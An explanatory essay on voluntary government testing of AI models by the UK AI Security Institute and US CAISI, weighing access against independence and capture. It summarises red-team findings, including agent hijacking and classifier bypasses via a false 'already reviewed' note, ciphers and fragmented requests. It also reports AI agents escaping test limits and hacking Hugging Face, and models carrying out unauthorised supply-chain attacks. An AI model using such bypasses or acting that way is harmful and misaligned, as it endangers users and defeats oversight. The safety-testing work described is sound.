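# Independence and cooperative access in voluntary government testing of AI models

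## What are voluntary AI testing bodies, and what do developers give them?

Voluntary AI testing bodies are public institutes that examine advanced AI models by agreement with the developers, the companies that train and release those models. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing those abilities. The two best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both need developers' permission for pre-deployment access, the ability to test a model before its public release. People disagree about how blunt the testers can be with developers without losing that access.

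### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a task force it had formed that spring. AISI's website lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

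The AI Safety Institute's original programme covered four areas: abilities that would help a malicious user, for instance in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of a model's safeguards; and loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. One reason was that tests may fail to find the limits of what a model can do. The position had changed little by October 2026, when the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements"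 for developers.

CAISI is smaller and much less settled. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and also began as an AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (Dinner, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, 2026). It signed its May 2026 agreements as CAISI, which remains the convenient name.

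CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

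CAISI's remit covers a narrower range of dangers than AISI's but includes more duties of other kinds. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems. CAISI is also meant to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government, help industry develop voluntary standards, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. It therefore both tests companies' products and speaks up for those companies abroad. AISI's founding paper gives it no equivalent duty, although the British government has its own interest in keeping AI investment in the country.

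### The agreements

AI companies first promised access in May 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree at a Downing Street meeting that British officials could test their models before release. The following month he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) reports that nobody had yet settled what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which would have let them run, alter and inspect the models at will. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. The officials found that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, dropped the request, and concluded that keeping good relations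 with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched AISI around the same time. Governments at the summit agreed that responsibility for safety is shared, and that they would share test results with one another when they could do so securely. None of this required developers to submit models, but by January 2025 AISI had tested 16, including at least three leading models before their public release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

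The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered early access, joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models still unreleased. CAISI had meanwhile renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The terms of a voluntary agreement can evidently change when the government changes, as well as when a developer changes its mind.

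AISI's access to models still depends on developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it this power would take legislation. They add that AISI can no longer take access for granted, after the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from it. The interruption lasted 17 days.

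### What access consists of

"Access" covers very different things, and what a tester can find out depends heavily on which of them it has.

The shallowest kind of access is to the public product, which anybody can use. Testers can see what ordinary users can make the model do and how well the safeguards hold, with little help from the developer. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had publicly released the model's weights. The drawback is that any dangerous ability testers find is already available to the public, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

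Developers benefit most from testing when they share an early version of a model, because they can still change it before launch. The British and American institutes jointly tested one version of Claude and found that it was better than any model they had yet tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The model usually stays on the developer's computers during testing, so the developer's staff might watch the tests, and some researchers feared that a company could then adjust its model to pass them. According to TIME, AISI and the companies reached a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and AISI would type nothing classified into the models. AISI's testers ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Its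 chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, reasons that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one. The American agreements of 2026 allow for testing in classified environments, which should make such substitutions less necessary.

NIST says developers also "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, either because they were trained to or because a separate filter blocks the answer. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguard caught that particular wording, but not whether the model could have given a good explanation. That ability matters if a user later finds a way around the refusal or a thief steals the weights. Testers can measure it when the safeguards are reduced, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate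 Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* gives this as CAISI's reason for wanting such versions. The tester still needs the ordinary version to judge how much protection the safeguards add.

A still deeper level of access covers the developer's internal documents and the model's reasoning records. The documents can show how the developer trained the model, what its own tests found and which problems it chose to accept. In 2023 the British government complained that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies and that no outsider could verify the results. More outside testing narrows that gap, but closing it requires the underlying files. Reasoning records are the working notes that many current models write before they answer. They can help a tester distinguish a model that lacked the skill for a task from one that detected it was being tested and held back, since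 both may get the same score. AISI lists "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among its resources.

Testers get the deepest access when they work alongside the developer's staff. They can question the people who built the model and propose experiments that need the company's equipment or a look at the model's internal workings. Irving told TIME that, with the access AISI then had, some of the experiments needed for real confidence that a dangerous behaviour is absent could only be done at the companies. He did not rule out asking for weights again. The AI Security Institute's home page now features a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, an example of this closer cooperation. The drawback is that a tester who helped design a safeguard may later have to report on whether it works.

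Deeper access exposes more of what the developer would rather keep private, and is harder for the tester to get without the developer's consent. A company could punish a troublesome tester without shutting it out completely, by continuing to supply early versions of its models but withholding deeper access.

### Independence, leverage and capture

A tester is independent if it is free to choose its tests, reach its own judgement and publish it without the developer's consent. In practice, people use the word for at least four things: legal status, funding, staffing, and control over tests and publication. AISI and CAISI are more independent in some of these respects than in others.

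Both bodies have weak legal independence. Each sits inside a government department and answers to its political head, so a government that wants good relations with AI companies can pass that priority on to them. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the office could soften findings in deference to the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

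The institutes' independence is strongest in their funding. Taxpayers fund both, and neither relies on fees from the companies it examines, as a commercial auditor does. Even so, a budget of $10 million allows only limited scrutiny of five very large developers. OpenAI has urged policymakers to spend more on CAISI, which suggests that it does not fear CAISI's testing and may prefer it to regulation.

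Staffing is more awkward because testers may end up judging former colleagues or future employers, although that doesn't prove they are biased. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its senior scientists include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI has little choice but to hire from the companies, because few people elsewhere know how to test these models well. The government also pays less than the companies do, so some of its testers will presumably go back.

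Control over tests and publication comes closest to the purpose of independence. The no-logs compromise gave AISI real privacy in its testing, but as of January 2025 AISI often did not disclose its results, or whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The public learned from a journalist about its test of Gemini Ultra, which found no significant new risks. CAISI stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems were performing, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. In November it did release draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help that a model gives its user. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI told the government that current safety methods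 have "significant limitations". General methods and warnings like these are easy to publish because no single company has to answer for them.

A tester can be independent without being hostile. It can show a developer its draft, correct factual mistakes, keep trade secrets and stay pleasant, and still publish a damning conclusion. A tester whose reports need the company's approval has no independence, however abrasive it is. Courtesy becomes a problem only when it starts to determine what goes into the report.

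Goodwill is a developer's willingness to give access that it does not owe. Leverage is anything that would hurt a developer if it refused or obstructed a tester. A law would provide leverage, and the threat of bad press or of losing a government contract might too. A tester with little leverage has to depend on goodwill. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving said, adding that such a relationship is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. Capture is what happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of the firms it examines instead of the public's. It can happen without bribery, when officials who need a company's cooperation next month, and who like and respect the people there, make a series of small accommodations that are each reasonable at the time. The British retreat over model weights in 2023 could be read as the first of these accommodations, or as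 officials giving up something they did not yet need.

Some argue that a tougher, more independent tester would lose the developer goodwill that its access depends on, and would end up knowing less about the most dangerous models. Others argue that a tester that cooperates with developers but has no leverage over them is already captured by the companies it tests, and that its access mainly benefits those companies.

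## Why might a tougher tester lose access?

The main argument for cooperation is that it has worked. Developers have shown government testers things that outsiders rarely see, the testers have found serious weaknesses, and the developers have fixed many of them, in one case within a working day. No law required developers to do any of this, so anyone who wants a tougher tester has to explain why developers would keep giving it this access.

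### What joint testing has produced

The best-documented results come from 2025. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with CAISI and AISI.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI had early access to the product and kept attacking it after release. Other protections seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker until the team combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions that turn it against its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the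 flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and went deeper. Starting in May 2025, its testers tried to bypass the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological attacks. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning records of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining the classifiers that flag dangerous content.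 OpenAI does not say how long these repairs took.

AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks (general methods of getting round a model's safeguards), but this now took sophisticated techniques. Finding them also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker during the attempt.

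Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block attempts to get round a model's safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers also received models at every level of protection from none to full, details of how the safeguards worked, records of known vulnerabilities, and the scores that the classifiers gave to each exchange. The testers found that they could get material past the filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also hid dangerous requests in ciphers and broke harmful text into fragments that looked innocent. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of the others. After the testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the whole safeguard, because blocking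 only that attack would have left similar ones open. Anthropic gives no repair times, though it mentions daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

The depth of this access is the best argument for staying on good terms with developers. A law could make a company hand over a model, but it could less easily make the company's engineers build a special test setup the day after a tester notices something. OpenAI admits that AISI had tools and information that no real attacker would have, so some of the faults were harder to exploit than one might assume from the number of reports. But those tools and information also allowed AISI to find them before anyone else did.

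Governments also know things that companies do not. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was already running on real conversations and that Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

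Citing the UK science department's annual report for 2025–26, Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a broader but vaguer figure of "dozens of vulnerabilities" identified by AISI's pre-deployment testing. Across developers, AISI's testers now need longer to find a universal jailbreak, which once took them only minutes, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The article adds that they could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested, and that some companies' protections were much better than others'. Even people who want a law give cooperation some credit. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers over model access as a critical gap, but agreed that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's "invaluable work" possible.

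It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report faults. Most of the detail also comes from the two companies, which had an incentive to make the partnerships look good. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, and NIST did the same for CAISI.

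A bigger limitation is that the developers already wanted to fix most of these faults, since no company wants strangers taking over its customers' accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a finding that delayed a launch or forced it to give up a profitable feature. Relying on goodwill worked well in 2025, when the repairs were inexpensive and both sides wanted them, but an expensive repair would have been a much harder test.

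### The warnings against regulation

In September 2024 the British government was drafting a bill that would reportedly have made developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and moved AISI out of its department. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, gathered people from universities, civil society and industry to advise on it. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, though they did not have to endorse every point. The resulting paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), recommends that AISI should not become a regulator. It argues that companies respect AISI for its technical skill, much as they respect NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which are not regulators either. It also argues that AISI would lose this trusted position and its productive relationship with industry if it enforced rules as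 well.

The paper also says that Britain has little bargaining power. Most AI development happens abroad, so restricting a model only in the UK would do little for safety. Asking companies for too much access might encourage other countries to ask for the same, which would put trade secrets at risk. The companies made much the same argument in 2023, when they refused to hand over their models' weights.

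The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to have a legal basis, operational freedom and little political control, and thought this would help its relationship with industry. It also wanted AISI to monitor whether companies complied with any binding rules and publish the results, which ministers could use as evidence for imposing penalties. This monitoring role could strain the relationship, because a company may see little difference between a tester that fines it and one whose report leads to a fine.

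Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made a different argument on 6 December 2026, that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared this to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Reynolds told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. If Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models", Reynolds said, "That would be counterproductive".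 Faisal (2026) gives the fullest account of the interview in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, and adds that Reynolds applied the same reasoning to a law that would force companies to submit their models for independent testing.

Reynolds is right about where the models come from. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters beyond Britain's legal reach. But his conclusion also assumes that a developer would give up its British customers rather than take a compulsory test, and neither Faisal nor Business Quarter reports him naming a developer that had threatened to do so. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that AISI was already receiving recent models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A law that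 required only what developers already provide would change little for them. They would have more reason to leave if it also included a power to publish the results or delay a release.

The government has not ruled out legislation. Narayan said it could eventually form part of the government's approach, and in September a spokesperson said ministers "should not assume" existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

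Reynolds was talking about a law, and about whether British businesses and public services can get advanced AI at all. Harsher reports from a tester would not directly change either. The Tony Blair Institute comes closer to discussing a tester's relationship with developers, but it objects to enforcement and asks for more public reporting. So neither quite argues that a tester would lose access because of its candour, meaning its willingness to publish damaging findings or act on them. Someone can still make that argument, and some simple algebra makes it clearer.

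### The participation condition

Imagine a developer deciding whether to let a tester examine its next model. It has to weigh six things:

- B is the benefit of being tested. This includes free expert help in finding faults and the reassurance that testing gives customers. It can also include political benefits. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for federal testing through a stronger CAISI as part of a single national system, which would suit a company facing different laws in different states.
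- R is the cost of refusing, such as bad publicity or an irritated government customer.
- K is the fixed cost of taking part, whatever the tester finds. Engineers have to prepare special versions of the model and attend meetings, and the company has to trust outsiders with its secrets.
- c is the tester's candour, the share of damaging findings that it will publish or act on. It runs from 0 to 1.
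- p is the chance that the tester makes a damaging finding.
- L is the developer's loss if such a finding comes out, for instance through lost sales or a delayed launch.

The developer takes part as long as

B + R ≥ K + c × p × L

The left side is what it gains by agreeing, including the trouble it avoids by not refusing. The right side is what it expects to lose. Rearranging gives the highest candour that the developer will put up with:

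highest c = (B + R − K) / (p × L)

If the answer comes out above 1, the developer will accept even a tester that publishes everything.

Suppose B is 4, R is 1, K is 2, p is 0.3 and L is 20. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 6, so the developer will accept candour of up to 0.5. A tester would therefore lose access if it published or acted on more than half of its damaging findings.

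Two obvious changes would loosen this limit. If refusing does the developer more harm, so that R rises from 1 to 4, the highest acceptable candour rises to 1. How a government might bring that about without a testing law is a separate problem. Halving L to 10 has the same effect. A tester might do this by giving the developer time to repair a fault before the report is published, since a report about a repaired fault does much less damage. OpenAI could describe the hijacking of ChatGPT Agent in its own announcement largely because it had already fixed the problem.

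If p doubles to 0.6, as for a developer whose models are more dangerous or whose safeguards are worse, the highest acceptable candour falls to 0.25. The riskiest developers therefore leave first as a tester becomes more candid.

This could make toughness self-defeating. Take three developers that are identical except that the chance of a damaging finding is 0.1 for the first, 0.3 for the second and 0.6 for the third. The tester has to treat them all alike. With the other numbers as before, the average results from one round of testing are:

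| Tester's candour | Developers that take part | Damaging findings | Findings published or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All three | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | First and second | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | First only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The tester that publishes everything publishes the least overall, because it only gets to examine the safest developer. It also finds a tenth as many faults as the mildest tester, and developers can't repair faults they don't know about. This is the strongest argument for cooperation, because even a tester that cared only about public safety might choose to hold back after seeing this table.

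The table's result depends on which developers it includes. If all three had a 0.1 chance of a damaging finding, full candour would drive nobody away. The table also assumes that the public infers nothing from a refusal. If people took refusal as a sign that a developer had something to hide, refusing would be less attractive, and some of the risky developers would stay.

A tester can be tougher in several ways in this model. Publishing more raises c, demanding model weights or internal documents raises K, and getting better at the job raises p, which also matters. At the limit, c times p always equals (B + R − K) / L, which is 0.15 with the original numbers. A tester at that limit that doubled its chance of finding something damaging would therefore have to halve its candour to keep the same developer, and the public would hear bad news as often as before.

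The model is also useful for assessing Reynolds's argument. A testing law raises R because a developer that refused testing could no longer legally sell its model in the country. But a foreign developer can always leave, so R can't rise above what the British market is worth to that developer. This may be a real constraint for the UK, but it is much weaker for the United States, which American developers could hardly abandon.

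The model does not account for other governments. AISI's access was interrupted in September 2026 at the White House's request, and it is not clear that AISI could have prevented this by behaving differently.

### Is the benefit of testing really fixed?

The calculations so far use the same value of B, the benefit of being tested, for every developer and every tester. This is their weak point, because B probably varies.

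A developer with more faults gains more from hearing about them. Suppose most of the benefit comes from repairs, and each damaging finding is worth 10 because the developer can fix the problem before an attacker or a customer runs into it. Add a fixed benefit of 1, so that B is 1 + 10p. The original developer, with p at 0.3, still has a B of 4 and accepts candour of up to 0.5. The riskier one, with p at 0.6, now has a B of 7 and the same limit of 0.5, so it no longer leaves first.

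That fits what happened in 2025 quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with testers who repeatedly broke their safeguards, presumably because the companies wanted to know where the safeguards failed. It works less well for a fault that mainly hurts other people, or that the developer can only remove by delaying or weakening its product. Finding such a fault brings the developer little benefit, so B hardly rises with p, and the riskier developers again have more reason to leave.

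B may also rise with a tester's candour, because a pass from a tester that sometimes fails models is worth more than one from a tester that never does. Some company statements suggest this. OpenAI wrote that working with organisations that have the means and the motive to test rigorously strengthens confidence in its products, and Anthropic called independent evaluation "increasingly important". Such statements are easy to make in an announcement about successful partnerships, and neither company offered there to let a tester publish without the company's consent.

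Suppose they mean it, though, and let B be 4 + 3c. For the original developer, full candour now raises the benefit from 4 to 7. Adding R brings the left side of the condition to 8, equal to the right side, so the developer will accept a tester that publishes everything, and the tradeoff disappears. If the developer valued candour less, the limit would still rise above 0.5 but stay below 1.

The developer with p at 0.6 gains much less. Its limit rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33, and even that is an overestimate, because the calculation gives it the same reputational benefit as its safer rival. In practice it would pass less often and have fewer good results to show its customers. A reputation for candour would therefore help a tester most with safer developers.

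## How could dependence on goodwill bend a tester's judgement?

A tester that can guess how much candour a developer will tolerate has a reason to stay below that level. This is the main argument that cooperation without leverage is capture. The company doesn't need to make threats, because officials who want to see its next model can work out what would annoy it. In practice, a tester's candour would depend on hundreds of small decisions about which test to run and how to word a paragraph, rather than being set once, as the participation condition assumes. On this view, the deep access of 2025 made the problem worse, because a tester with more access has more to lose.

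### Who decides what the tester sees

If access is voluntary, a developer can shape even an honest tester's report by deciding which model to share, when to share it and how much of it to open up.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, made this complaint in *Safety first?* (2024), six months after AISI's launch. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the requested early access to their latest models. Developers that did cooperate usually let testers send prompts to a model but not examine its training data. The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. Small changes to a product can override the safety features of the model underneath.

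The complaint about prompts is now partly out of date, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has since received safeguard prototypes, internal policies and reasoning records. The version problem is harder to solve. In November 2025 AISI published the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and one of the models tested was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can still change a snapshot before release, so the tester has to test the released model again to be sure about it.

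Developers also control what testers hear about events inside the company. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

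In the United States, it has become harder even to find out what the developers agreed to. Congressman Ro Khanna cited public reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm*, 2026).

### Softened findings and reviewed drafts

There is no publicly known case of AISI or CAISI softening a finding so that a developer would invite it back. The closest thing to a specific accusation comes from oliritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the writer argues that companies get a "useful free service" from AISI, and gives the example of its evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in spring 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The writer says the evaluation emphasised the model's increased capabilities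 as much as its risks.

That charge is difficult to assess, because a model's skill at hacking is also what makes it dangerous. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* treats the same evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. But the criticism points to a real weakness. A finding that a model is unusually good at hacking worries governments but may impress customers, whereas a finding that it attacks people without instructions has no such appeal. A tester under pressure could gradually come to favour the more flattering kind of finding without publishing anything false, so checking its reports for accuracy would not reveal the bias.

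AISI has also published unflattering findings. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The White House's request that developers withhold new models from AISI was still in force that day, so an institute inclined to keep quiet until its access returned would have had a strong reason to wait. In October AISI also examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during an AISI test. This is weaker evidence of candour, because AISI had to explain its own part in the incident.

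The reported cause of CAISI's silence is political, though the silence looks more suspicious. In June 2026 a senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are right, the centre lost control over publication to its own government, which is a serious loss of independence but not evidence of capture by developers.

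Draft reviews give developers a more direct way to influence a tester's judgement. A company that is shown a draft to correct factual errors may also dispute the conclusions, and a tester who needs access to the company's next model may give way. No example involving AISI or CAISI has become public, but this is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see the drafts and cannot tell which sentences in a published report were negotiated.

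In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the public account themselves, which gave them more control than a right of review would have. Both admitted to embarrassing faults, but they chose what to include. The AI Security Institute said at the time that its work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. It could do both through private reports without ever publishing a damaging finding.

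### Staff who move between institutes and developers

AISI recruited from AI developers from the beginning. It hired leaders from DeepMind by February 2024 and appointed Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as chief technology officer by that May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, which covered economic growth as well as security. She was therefore helping to run the tester while advising on a policy of attracting AI investment. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, and became AISI's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which is not an AI developer.

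People have also moved the other way. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco, according to CEPA. Matt Clifford's move is more contentious. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA job. In her letter, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. ARIA doesn't test models, but it and Anthropic both help fund AISI's grants for alignment research.

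None of these moves shows that anyone changed a finding. CEPA's article even credits hiring from developers with helping to build trust with companies. Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the article, is a Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA, which has a policy of intellectual independence. A company may trust its former employees because they are competent and discreet, or because they share its views about which risks matter. Shared assumptions seem more likely to cause bias than favours for old friends, and they are harder to notice. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted any British AI bill to answer several questions, including who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

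The case of Collin Burns shows the difficulty of excluding people from the developers. Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was director of CAISI for only days in April 2026. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had decided to go in another direction. But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Banning everyone from the developers would leave a tester short of qualified people, while letting officials decide case by case allows a government to keep out people from companies it dislikes.

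### Joint research and company money

AISI also does research with the companies whose models it tests. On 11 December 2025 it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two organisations would publish together. The organisations planned to study ways of monitoring a model's reasoning, AI's social and emotional effects on users, and its effects on the economy. AISI has also published work with Anthropic on data poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data. In May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft that includes research on testing safeguards.

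These projects give AISI knowledge that it could hardly get otherwise. They also give its researchers a professional stake in methods they have developed with a company, and may make them reluctant to endanger the next joint paper. An obvious precaution would be to keep the people who test Gemini separate from those who do research with Google DeepMind. Neither organisation mentioned such a separation when it announced the agreement.

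The research agreement is also part of a larger bargain. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which the science department and the company signed on the same day, covers both preparing for advanced AI and carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. The memorandum runs for 36 months and includes the adoption of AI in public services, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). A damaging report on Gemini could therefore embarrass AISI's own department, which would have a reason to want it softened even if Google DeepMind never complained.

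In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government presents close working relationships as an advantage because they have helped Britain and the companies to fix faults before models come into wide use. The repairs made in 2025 support this argument. But a close relationship may help with repairs and still make testers less candid, so the repairs don't show that the testers' judgement is unaffected.

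Company money is the most visible tie. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research into making AI systems do what people intend. It began with more than £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no separate figures for the other companies.

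The main safeguard is how AISI chose the projects. It shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant, which the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer, did not influence this process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could receive funding.

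Companies could indirectly influence the fund through its expert advisers, who the AI Security Institute says "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Most of the advisers are academics, but they include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Still, money is probably a weaker source of dependence than access. The grants go to outside researchers, not AISI's testers, and OpenAI's whole contribution equals about a twelfth of AISI's annual funding. The government could replace that money fairly easily, but only OpenAI can provide early access to its models. There may also be little new money at stake. AISI promised a second round of grants for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against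 becoming a research funder, though their worry is that it would overstretch the technical staff.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute and other critics

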